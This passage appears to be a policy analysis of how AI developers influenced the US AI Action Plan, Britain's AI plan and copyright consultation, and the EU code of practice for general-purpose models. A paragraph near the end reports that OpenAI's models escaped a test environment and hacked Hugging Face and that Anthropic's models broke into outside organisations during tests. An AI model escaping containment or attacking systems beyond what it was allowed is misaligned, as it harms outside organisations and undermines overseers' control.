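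The copyright request failed even though three of the largest developers made it and the administration was friendly to them. Publishers got no support for licensing either, consistent with Platformer's prediction in March that Trump was unlikely to give Hollywood or journalists a victory. At the launch event, Trump said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learn from, but the plan did not adopt this view as policy. Officials may have preferred to leave the question to the courts, which were already hearing several lawsuits about it.

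The plan only partly matches what developers asked for on procurement, because it adds a condition they had not requested. The government would buy large language models only from developers who ensure that their systems are "free from top-down ideological bias". Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) lists this among the principles behind the whole plan. The condition is nearly the opposite of Google's request that agencies avoid special purchasing requirements for a product just because it contains AI.

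The administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, as Anthropic had wanted, a month after the company's submission. In July, the administration said it would let Nvidia resume sales.

Only on 7 July, about two weeks before the plan came out, did Anthropic propose that the largest developers be required to publish how they assess major risks, and that lying about compliance be illegal. It suggested a threshold such as $100 million in annual revenue, according to Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025). The plan was probably almost finished by then, so its omission of the idea is weak evidence that officials considered and rejected it. The omission also suited Google, which had asked the government to oppose broad disclosure requirements, but a list of adopted provisions would not show this kind of success.

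### Who influenced whom

The White House published no drafts, so outsiders cannot check whether a provision appeared only after a company asked for it. The next best check is to compare the plan with what the administration had promised before the comments arrived. Several of the matches between company requests and the plan then look like weaker evidence of influence, since the plan mirrors many of Trump's existing aims, as the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte noted in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025).

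Energy is the clearest example of a developer asking the government to do more of what it was already doing. Anthropic's submission commended the administration for making energy supply a "Day 1 priority", so the company knew that officials were already working on it. Trump had also ordered a general programme of deregulation in January 2025. In July 2024, under President Biden, the Commerce Department had advised against restricting open-weight models, and Meta asked officials to maintain that position.

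The government can also influence what companies ask for. On the first page of their submissions, OpenAI and Google both quoted Vice President Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit, in which he dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Platformer noted how rarely the companies then used the word "safety". It counted one use by OpenAI, but there were at least three, including one in the name of the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic presented the dangers of AI as national security problems. If companies work out what officials want to hear and then ask for it, their requests will match the plan's final text even if nobody in government reads them.

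Federal testing is the most plausible case of real influence. In March 2025 the AI Safety Institute was losing staff to mass firings, and the administration had said little to suggest it would survive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all asked the government to keep some ability to test models. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI instead of closing it, and the plan gave it new work on security risks and Chinese models. Many organisations had defended the institute, including the consumer group Public Knowledge in the letter of October 2024, so the industry and its allies may have saved it together, but no single company can take the credit. Officials may also have wanted a laboratory to examine Chinese models after DeepSeek released a strong one in January.

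Some endorsers claimed to have influenced the plan. The National Association of Wholesaler-Distributors, for instance, was pleased to see "several" of its recommendations in it. Such claims are weak evidence of influence, because a trade association has a reason to tell its members that officials listened.

### The White House's list of admirers

On 24 July, the day after the plan was published, the White House released *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan*, which contains statements from 52 endorsers: 20 companies, 22 trade or professional bodies, and ten think tanks or advocacy groups. A remark by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, appears above the statements and praises Trump without mentioning the plan.

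A few of the 52 did not strictly endorse the plan either. Amazon wrote that it supports work on consistent standards. Zoom's head of global affairs described "an inspiring day". The Oil and Gas Workers Association thanked Trump for a separate executive order on data centres. Others praised the parts that affected their own industries. The miners' association welcomed the protection of existing coal plants, and the estate agents hoped that the government would extend faster permits to housing.

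Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are on the list, but OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are not. This doesn't mean they opposed the plan. The list includes trade associations that represent some of them, such as BSA. In a submission to OSTP that October, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was "pleased" to see the plan recognise how critical AI is to national interests.

Five of the plan's endorsers, IBM, BSA, TechNet, SIIA and the US Chamber of Commerce, had also praised the Senate's roadmap 14 months earlier. The roadmap centred on public spending, while the plan came from a Republican president and centred on removing rules. An organisation that welcomes both resembles the developer that endorses nearly everything, so its refusal would have been more informative than its praise. But the White House chose which statements to print, so the list could not include a refusal.

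The plan's introduction quotes Vance's claim that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents". This is the familiar argument that large companies can bear the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones, used here as a reason not to regulate. Meta, a large developer, called the plan to remove such regulation "a bold step", which suggests that it expected to lose more from new rules than it would gain from the burden on its rivals.

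### What the quotations left out

The White House cut Anthropic's statement heavily. It printed the first three sentences, in which the company was "encouraged" by the plan and noted how many recommendations matched its own, and then skipped to the closing paragraphs. The very next sentence in Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called strict export controls and transparency standards "crucial next steps". The cut also removed these points:

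- Anthropic would have liked the plan to do more on transparency.
- It thought that selling the H20 to China would "squander an opportunity" to extend America's lead, and urged the administration to keep the controls.
- It would continue to oppose attempts to stop states from protecting their citizens if the federal government failed to act.

The White House did keep a closing clause about catastrophic risks and "strong export controls". A careful reader could guess from this that Anthropic had reservations, but would not learn that the company was criticising a decision the administration had just made.

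Anthropic praised the faster permits, the government's plans to use more AI, the research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and the support for CAISI. Because it also criticised the administration, which could award or withhold contracts, its praise is more credible than praise from companies that liked everything. Its criticism was also compatible with its interests. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so a duty to publish one would have added little to its costs but created more work for developers without one.

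Other endorsers left their disappointments out of their original statements. Meta did not get the executive order on fair use that it had asked for, but its statement is about competition with China and its own investments in data centres. In March, BSA (2025) had asked the government to expand NAIRR, the shared pool of computing power for researchers. In the plan, the government promises only to build the foundations for a "lean and sustainable" version. BSA's chief executive, Victoria Espinel, listed the recommendations that officials had adopted but did not mention this request.

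### Labour, consumer and children's groups

No union federation or major civil rights group is among the 52 that praised the plan. That same week, more than 90 organisations, including labour, consumer and environmental groups, backed a rival "People's AI Action Plan". They objected that lobbyists for technology and oil companies were writing the rules. The 52 include Chevron and the National Mining Association as well as Meta and Amazon, which gives the objection some support. But the developers did not get what they wanted on copyright, so they did not fully control the plan's contents.

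The objections on substance are stronger. In its chapter on workers, the plan recommends training, tax relief for training and better data on how AI affects jobs, all of which could help both employers and workers. But the chapter gives employees no new rights when an employer uses AI to monitor or replace them, although unions have sought such rights elsewhere. Anthropic and BSA had both asked for better labour data, so on this point the plan came closer to the developers' idea of helping workers than to the unions'.

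The White House ordered a review of all Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under the previous administration, to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". The commission is the main federal consumer protection agency, so groups that rely on it had reason to worry. The Consumer Choice Center, whose name may suggest a consumer protection group but which favours light regulation, found this provision "especially encouraging".

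None of the plan's 30 chapter headings mentions children. Groups such as Common Sense Media had campaigned against the moratorium on state laws because states were doing most of the work to protect children from harmful AI products. The plan put states' funding at risk, which raised a similar problem. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union called this "a significant threat" in an interview with CFO Dive, because officials had defined the money at stake so broadly. The plan explicitly leaves room for prudent state laws, but a state could rely on that only if it could tell in advance which of its laws the administration would consider prudent.

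### From praise to testing

The plan's chapter on testing led some AI developers to make or change agreements with the government. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had made similar agreements with the AI Safety Institute in August 2024, renegotiated theirs to fit the plan.

| Developer | On the list of July 2025 | Agreement with CAISI by May 2026 |
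| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | Yes | New |
| Anthropic | Yes, with its objections cut | Renegotiated |
| Meta | Yes | Not among the five |
| Amazon | Yes | Not among the five |
| OpenAI | No | Renegotiated |
| Google | No | New |
| Microsoft | No | New |

Praise for the plan did not predict which developers would take part. All three developers missing from the list had agreements, compared with two of the four on it. Companies' requests in March 2025 were a better guide. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all requested federal testing, and all three later accepted it. This is a small group, and two of its members had agreements before the plan existed. Still, requesting a particular arrangement commits a company to more than praise does, because officials can later offer that arrangement.

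The plan may have influenced the decisions of Google, Microsoft and xAI to sign testing agreements with CAISI. It gave CAISI a clear task and the president's approval, so a company that signed could present testing as cooperation with the administration. But models became far more capable in the ten months between the plan and the new agreements, and the companies might have wanted government testing by 2026 even without the plan. Google also had a commercial reason to sign, since testing in the United States supported its argument that other countries should not demand their own tests.

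In 2025, OpenAI asked for relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary testing. It continued the testing even though Congress had not preempted those laws, which suggests that it valued the arrangement for other reasons, such as access to the government's expertise or contracts. The government therefore had to concede less than OpenAI's original offer implied.

All five companies accepted duties they had chosen and could help define. Their agreements are evidence that developers will act on a policy they like when the burden is modest, but they are weak evidence of how the same companies would respond to a test that could block a release.

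The government did not always follow the plan. One of its aims was to export American AI to allies and partners, but by July 2026 the administration had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) presents the order as a blow to that aim. Anthropic had praised much of the plan and kept its testing agreement, but neither gave it any right to make the administration follow the plan.

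## Two British proposals: the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the copyright consultation

The British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025, ten days before President Trump told his staff to write an AI plan. It called for more data centres, more public computing power and wider use of AI in public services. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, accepted all 50 of its recommendations the same day. Four weeks earlier, his government had opened a consultation on copyright and said it preferred to let developers train models on protected works unless the owners objected. AI companies liked the direction of both proposals. By March 2026 the government counted three-quarters of the plan as done and had abandoned its preferred option on copyright.

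### The author and his investments

The plan's author was Matt Clifford, a venture capitalist who had helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute under the previous government. He worked on the plan as lead reviewer for six weeks in the summer of 2024 and became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities the day it came out.

Clifford co-founded and ran Entrepreneur First, which invests in start-ups. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), a register published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists about 40 companies in which he held or had held shares directly, including Helsing, which makes military AI, and the San Francisco Compute Company, which sells computing time. As adviser, he agreed to make no new investments in AI and to stay out of public purchasing decisions and Entrepreneur First's investment decisions. He also agreed to try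 to sell his stake in the AI company Faculty for no more than it was worth when he signed, and soon did so.

The register was incomplete. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* describes a longer list, obtained under freedom of information law, with interests in nearly 500 technology firms. The investigative newsletter had already reported, in *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*, that the register omitted Clifford's role at an AI investment fund. But it understood that he had told DSIT about the fund, in which case the department was responsible for the omission.

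The conditions in the register apply to the adviser post, which Clifford took up after writing the plan. They also suit decisions about a single company better than a plan for a whole industry. Clifford could leave the room when officials discussed a contract for Faculty, but an investor in hundreds of technology firms gains if the sector grows, and the plan was meant to make it grow. This doesn't show that his investments changed what he wrote, since ministers had asked for a plan for growth and would probably have got one from anyone they chose. He left the adviser post in July 2025, citing family reasons, according to TechMarketView's *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role* (2025).

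### Praise and money on launch day

The government ended its press release, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), with more than 20 statements of support. Dario Amodei of Anthropic described "a bold approach", and Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the plan set Britain "on the right path". Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cohere, Oracle, Salesforce and the trade associations techUK and Startup Coalition were also positive. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, praised the plan in the main text, where the government also announced that he would give it expert advice.

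Most of the new money came from companies that build or run data centres. Vantage planned to invest over £12 billion and Nscale $2.5 billion, while Kyndryl, an IT services company, planned up to 1,000 jobs in Liverpool. The government put the total at £14 billion and 13,250 jobs. It attributed 11,500 of the jobs to Vantage, but DSIT (2025) clarified two days later that over 10,000 of those were construction jobs spread over a decade. Part of Vantage's investment depended on planning permission and a timely grid connection. The plan promised to speed up both in new "AI Growth Zones", so Vantage had an obvious reason to support it.

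Amazon mentioned an £8 billion investment that it had already announced. Neither Amodei nor Lehane promised any investment in his statement, but their companies later signed non-binding memoranda of understanding with the government, Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July.

### How much of the plan happened

In *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), the government counted 38 of the 50 actions as met. It had designated five growth zones, opened a supercomputer in Bristol and set up a unit with up to £500 million to back British AI companies. According to the UK government's infographic (2026), public AI computing capacity had grown from 2 to 21 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second), against a target of 420 by 2030. Companies had pledged £68 billion since January 2025.

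The government itself named getting the growth zones "from designation to delivery" as a task for the following year. techUK welcomed the update in *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026) but wanted results. In *AI report card update* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin gave the government "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus" and noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation.

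In July 2026, Andy Burnham replaced Starmer and abolished DSIT. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (James Ball, 2026) describes how he scattered technology policy across government. In September, ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). That made it harder to tell who would finish the remaining 12 actions.

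### The copyright options and the developers' divided support

British law allows text and data mining, meaning the use of software to find patterns in large collections of works, without the owners' permission only for non-commercial research. A company that copies books or songs in Britain to train a commercial model therefore generally needs a licence. In the consultation, which ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, the government offered four options:

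- Option 0 would leave the law alone.
- Option 1 would require licences in all cases.
- Option 2 would create a broad exception for data mining, with no opt-out.
- Option 3, which the government preferred, would create an exception from which owners could opt out, and would require developers to be more open about their training data.

Owners would have to opt out of online mining in a machine-readable form, such as a website file with instructions for web crawlers to stay away. Similarly, one of the 50 recommendations in Clifford's plan was to make Britain's rules on text and data mining at least as competitive as those of the European Union, which already had an exception with an opt-out.

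Developers supported option 3 less firmly than they had supported the plan. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that Google backed a modified version, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued for option 2. Startup Coalition also preferred option 2. OpenAI feared that under option 3 it would have to check before each training run whether more owners had opted out, and then remove their works and retrain. Some members of techUK accepted option 3 as the "minimum bar necessary" to compete with other countries. The IP Federation, which represents companies with patents and other intellectual property, was among the strongest supporters of option 3 and wanted the change "without delay".

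Creators and developers made opposite predictions about the opt-out. Many creators expected it to fail because a songwriter cannot control every website that hosts a copy of a song, and an illustrator with thousands of images has no time to label them all. Several developers expected it to work so well that it would remove the most useful works from the exception, leaving it with little effect. Improving the opt-out to reassure creators would therefore have made the exception less useful to developers. Officials could not resolve the disagreement because nobody knew how many copyright owners would opt out.

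### What 11,500 replies can tell a government

The government received just over 11,500 responses to the copyright consultation, 10,112 of them through its online survey. DSIT's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gave the first breakdown, which counted only the online replies. The government added the emails in its report the following March.

| Option | Online replies | Online and email replies |
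| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 0. No change | 7% | 10% |
| 3. Exception with opt-out (preferred) | 3% | 3% |
| 2. Broad exception | 0.5% | Below 3% |

The preferred option thus had about 300 supporters online, many of them in the AI, technology and research sectors.

The 3% who supported the idea are a share of those who replied, not of the British public. A pollster chooses a sample that resembles the population, but people decide for themselves whether to reply to a consultation. Suppose a policy costs each of 100,000 creators £1,000 a year and saves each of 50 million other people £3. It saves £150 million in total and costs £100 million, but the creators will fill in a long form and almost nobody else will bother for £3. If the saving were only £1 each, the policy would cost more than it saved, and the replies would look the same. As with the comments on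 the American plan, a count also ignores how many people each reply represents.

A consultation is better at collecting arguments. About 80 officials read the replies to the copyright consultation, without using AI, and recorded respondents' reasons as well as their preferences. A government can also learn from a consultation how many people are ready to fight a proposal, and who they are.

### Did creative organisations stack the result?

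The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026), describes a "well-coordinated campaign" by rights holders. There is good evidence of coordination, since over 3,000 responses, just under a third of the total, used template letters or survey answers that interested organisations had distributed.

The template replies do not explain the lopsided result, though. Even if there were 3,300 of them, all submitted through the online survey and all backing option 1, removing them would leave option 1 with about 5,600 of the remaining 6,800 replies, or 82%, and option 3 with just over 4%. This calculation still includes people who heard about the consultation from a campaign and then wrote their own answers. But associations ordinarily tell their members about proposals that affect them, and a person who copies a letter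 may agree with all of it.

Creative organisations also had money at stake, so they deserve the same scrutiny as developers. UK Music, which represents the music industry, warned of losing millions in potential licensing revenue. Large publishers and record companies can negotiate licences for their catalogues, but the Creators' Rights Alliance told the government that few deals so far had benefited individual creators and that any payments would be very small. Stricter licensing could therefore help a record company much more than the musicians whose interests it cites. Opposition also came from beyond companies and celebrities. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee on culture, told the authors' society ALCS in *If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026) that she was struck by the opposition's "sheer depth and breadth" beyond stars such as Elton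 John and Paul McCartney.

### How the government dropped its preferred option

The creators' allies used a government data bill to press their case in Parliament. The House of Lords wanted to add copyright provisions to the bill, which went back and forth between the two houses until they agreed on a compromise. According to Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*, the compromise required the government to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI. Ministers then held roundtables with both industries and set up four working groups.

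On 18 March 2026, the government said in the report that an exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". It also rejected the broad exception that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted. Creators did not get the law they had asked for either. The government declined to extend British copyright law to models trained abroad and, for now, to make developers disclose their training data. It promised to gather more evidence and raised the possibility of a narrower exception, such as one for scientific research. The result was option 0, which a tenth of respondents had chosen, although many supporters of option 1 mainly wanted better enforcement of the existing law.

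Little changed over the rest of the year. Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* asked for a legal duty to disclose the works used in training. In August the government replied that it would look at best practice on transparency. In a letter of 13 October, *AI and copyright* (2026), Dinenage asked a minister who was now responsible for the subject. She also asked when the government would open its consultation on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's voice or face), which it had planned for the summer.

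The courts may act before ministers do. In 2025 the High Court ruled that a Stability AI image model was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because there was no evidence that it contained any of them. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, but Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* warns against expecting a complete answer.

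### Whether the developers' support mattered

Developers' praise probably didn't affect whether the government adopted the Action Plan. Starmer accepted every recommendation on the day of publication, and the government collected the statements to publicise that decision. The investments mattered more, since the growth zones depend on companies willing to build in them, but most of the investments came from data centre companies.

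Developers' support was not enough to get option 3 adopted, and their criticism may have contributed to its failure. The government hoped that a copyright exception would bring more AI training to Britain, but this looked less likely when OpenAI and Anthropic asked for something broader. In the March report, officials cited the AI sector's doubts alongside creators' objections, and concluded that an opt-out exception might not be decisive for many companies choosing where to train. There is less evidence that developers' support turned people against the proposal. The objections in the report are about consent, payment and practicality, and creators would have raised them even if no developer had supported it.

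The plan's burdens fell on taxpayers and people living near data centres, who had no national organisation to oppose it. The copyright proposal threatened the income of well-known creators, who already had associations to represent them. Ministers could also spend money and designate growth zones without changing the law, while a new copyright exception needed legislation, which gave the House of Lords a chance to resist.

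Comparing the plan's recommendations supports this explanation. The one on text and data mining had the same author, endorsers and promise from Starmer as the other 49, but the government dropped the reform it had chosen for implementing that recommendation. American developers also failed to get the copyright policy they wanted that year, under an administration that was at least as friendly to them.

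The effect of the opposition is harder to separate from the effect of needing a new law. Needing a law may itself cause delay, judging by another unfinished item in the plan, a "sandbox" in which companies could try out AI products that existing rules hold back. The sandbox would probably need new powers from Parliament. It met no campaign like the one over copyright, but after a year the government had got no further than asking for evidence.

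## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Since 2 August 2025, it has imposed duties on companies that offer in Europe general-purpose AI models (models that people can use for many different tasks). According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), legislators added these models late in the negotiations and left the duties vague. They relied on a code of practice to fill in the details. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the code on 10 July 2025.

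The code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every developer of general-purpose models and correspond to Article 53 of the Act, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. Developers document their models on a standard form and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55 and applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must work out how serious harm could occur, test for it and protect the models from theft.

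### What a signature commits a company to

A company joins the code by having someone senior enough to bind it sign a form. The European Commission then focuses on checking whether the company follows the code. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't join must show in some other way that it obeys the Act, for example with a "gap analysis" that compares its own measures with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

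*European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that following the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. The Commission maintains that the code adds no duties to those in the Act. A signatory can withdraw at any time.

Signing the code commits a company to much more than praising a report does. When Meta called the American action plan "a bold step", it made no promise that anyone could check. The Commission can ask Google, which signed the code, for evidence that outsiders evaluated its latest model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of annual sales for breaking the AI Act. No regulator had comparable powers over the voluntary promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023.

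### Who could speak to the drafters

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, first planned to draft the code in private. It opened the process after public and political pressure, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. It appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups, and the experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

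Most participants had little chance to speak. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reports that each meeting had ten preselected speakers, while everyone else typed questions into an online form. Companies that build the models also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, reports that 15 US companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and the investigators' sources said the organisers never sent those organisations the promised minutes. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

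A Commission spokesman replied that "no one received any 'structural favouring'" and that everyone could take part through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with workshops that only model developers could attend. A better defence is that these companies had to follow the code and knew most about testing their own models. IAPP's *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* makes this argument for giving developers a larger role, and criticises the dominance of academics among the chairs. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed developers. Google was right about the headcount, but participants who can't unmute themselves in a meeting have little influence on it.

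The developers' access continued after the third draft. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that the Commission met bilaterally with a few leading US companies and showed the latest text only to them. Nemitz was a senior Commission official until 2025, which makes the claim more credible, although the article argues against the companies' demands.

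Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner LobbyControl also complained to the European Ombudsman about two consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, won a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award while doing this work, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). The consultants organised meetings and summarised comments, which gave them less power than the chairs. They could still have left inconvenient objections out of their summaries.

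### What changed between the drafts

Unlike the Senate's working group and the White House, the chairs published their drafts, so outsiders can see which provisions changed and when.

| Provision | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Developers of the most advanced models must assess it | Moved to a list of risks for "potential consideration" | Not one of the four named risks, though developers must consider risks to fundamental rights |
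| Copyright in datasets obtained from others | "Copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information | No separate measure |
| Evaluation by outsiders | Easier for developers to exempt themselves | Harder for them to do so | Required, with two exceptions |

The change on discrimination is the best evidence that lobbying worked. After the second draft, Google and Microsoft sent EU governments papers in which they requested, in identical wording, that discrimination become an optional risk. The third draft made it optional, although civil society groups wanted the opposite. The identical wording suggests that the two companies coordinated or copied from the same source, but it doesn't show that the chairs copied from the companies.

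The chairs may also have had a legal reason, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and a much weaker model can also reject thousands of job applicants because of their race. Legislators who had negotiated the Act disagreed with this reading. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they told Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, that making the assessment of such risks voluntary was "never the intention". Another possible cause is American pressure, since Vice President Vance had attacked European regulation in February, a month before the third draft. The US government's letter against the code can't explain the change, because it reached the Commission only in April.

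Google and Microsoft had complained that the copyright rules in earlier drafts reversed the burden of proof. One participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry resistance on other subjects was "nothing compared to" what the drafters met on copyright. The third draft was softer, but the final code tightened one requirement. Developers must now build safeguards to prevent their models from producing infringing copies, whereas the third draft required reasonable efforts to reduce that risk.

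The rule on outside evaluation became less favorable to the industry during drafting, even though companies could cite a passage in the Act allowing either internal or external testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the final code requires independent experts to evaluate the most advanced models unless a model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or the developer can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, thought the third draft "considerably diluted" compared with the first, but welcomed the stricter rule on outside assessment. Companies would be unlikely to have accepted this rule if they had controlled the drafting. They probably had real influence over the list of risks and the copyright chapter, but didn't decide the whole outcome.

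Companies may also have influenced the first draft. MLex's *AI model providers quizzed ahead of EU code of practice's first draft* reports that the organisers asked Google, Microsoft and OpenAI about their existing practices before the chairs wrote it. The chairs knew that the code would be of little use if nobody signed it, and one civil society participant expected them to give the companies "enough to get them to sign". In a statement that the Future of Life Institute republished, the chairs of the safety chapter acknowledged "difficult trade-offs". Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) called for a public report on the drafting, including how to handle lobbying by such powerful companies.

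### Who signed, and why

A day after the code's publication, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not announced whether they would sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. The Commission now lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The table gives the reasons that five frontier developers announced in July 2025.

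| Developer | Decision | Its stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signing reflected its commitment to providing capable and secure models in Europe |
| Anthropic | Signed | The code advances transparency, safety and accountability |
| Google | Signed | It hoped the code would give Europeans access to good AI tools, but worried that the code and the Act would slow AI in Europe |
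| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | It supports AI safety, but thought the copyright rules went too far and other parts would harm innovation |
| Meta | Refused | The code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the Act |

Google criticised the code in the same announcement in which it agreed to sign, so legal convenience probably mattered more to it than agreement with the text. A hypothetical company might spend €10 million a year following the code, including €3 million on measures it thinks the Act doesn't require. If it didn't sign, it would save the €3 million but spend €5 million more on lawyers, gap analyses and extra questions from the AI Office. Signing would save it €2 million a year overall, so it should sign even though it considers nearly a third of the cost unjustified. If one copyright measure also put €50 million worth of training data at risk, it should refuse.

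xAI's choice looks more like a statement of what it believes, since it gave up the easier route to compliance on transparency and copyright. It may also have thought that the copyright chapter would simply cost too much. Anthropic's explanation fits its earlier positions. But the third draft drew largely on what companies were already doing, as the Ada Lovelace Institute observed, so the signature of a company that already had a safety policy is weak evidence of belief. Signing may still have helped Anthropic's reputation with European customers and officials.

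Bargaining explains more of what happened before July. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some in the EU had come to measure the code's success by how many large companies signed, which let companies weaken it by threatening not to sign. They say Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, while Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Meta's top lobbyist demanded significant changes before it would. Meta got some of the changes that the industry wanted and still refused, so either these were not enough or it was never going to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati suspect that US companies also refused in order to show support for their own government. Meta's timing is consistent with this, since it rejected the code on 18 July and praised the American plan within a week.

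Signatories keep some bargaining power. They sit on a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. The AI Office will review the text at least every two years, and a company that dislikes an updated version can decline to sign it.

### Signing while asking for a delay

Some signatories had tried to postpone the AI Act. In early July 2025, a week before the code came out, Mistral joined dozens of European companies in asking for a two-year pause. CCIA's European branch, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, had called for a pause in June. Mistral, Google and Amazon then signed the code within weeks. A company can want less regulation and still want a clear way to comply with existing law, so their signatures shouldn't count as support for the Act. It's harder to know what OpenAI and Anthropic asked for in private, because the workshop minutes were never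 shared.

The Commission did not pause the duties for general-purpose models, but in November 2025 it proposed a "Digital Omnibus" to loosen several digital laws, including parts of the AI Act on "high-risk" uses such as hiring. The duty to assess effects on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems now applies from December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

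LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the Omnibus with the positions of large technology companies and attributes much of it to their influence. Their lobbying may well have helped, but the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, which gave officials a separate reason to delay the rules for those systems. European manufacturers and banks had also wanted a delay.

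### Enforcement since August 2026

Signatories got their clearest advantage in the first year. The AI Office promised that, until August 2026, it would not fault them for breaking the Act if they had not yet carried out every commitment. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, the office also lacked full investigative powers and planned to rely on alerts from a panel of scientists. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* described several major developers as slow to disclose their training data.

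The Commission used its new powers within weeks. By late August it had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, which it didn't name (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) reports that these questions concerned copyright, and that selected developers of the most advanced models received a separate set on security. Virkkunen said that some developers received no security questions because they had already been in close dialogue with the Commission. Signing the code may have made such a dialogue easier, but without the names, outsiders can't check whether signatories were spared the security questions.

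Two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, have received the most public attention. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

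On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and the models were still in testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

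Signing the code did not protect OpenAI or Anthropic from scrutiny. Meta's models were also involved in a hacking incident that summer, but the reports of coming investigations name only the two signatories. Signing did not necessarily make things worse for them, since the incidents differed and the Commission may be questioning Meta privately.

In a November open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other advocacy groups urged EU leaders to enforce the code fully. They warned that the most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check, for example, how much computing power a developer used and how its models performed in tests.

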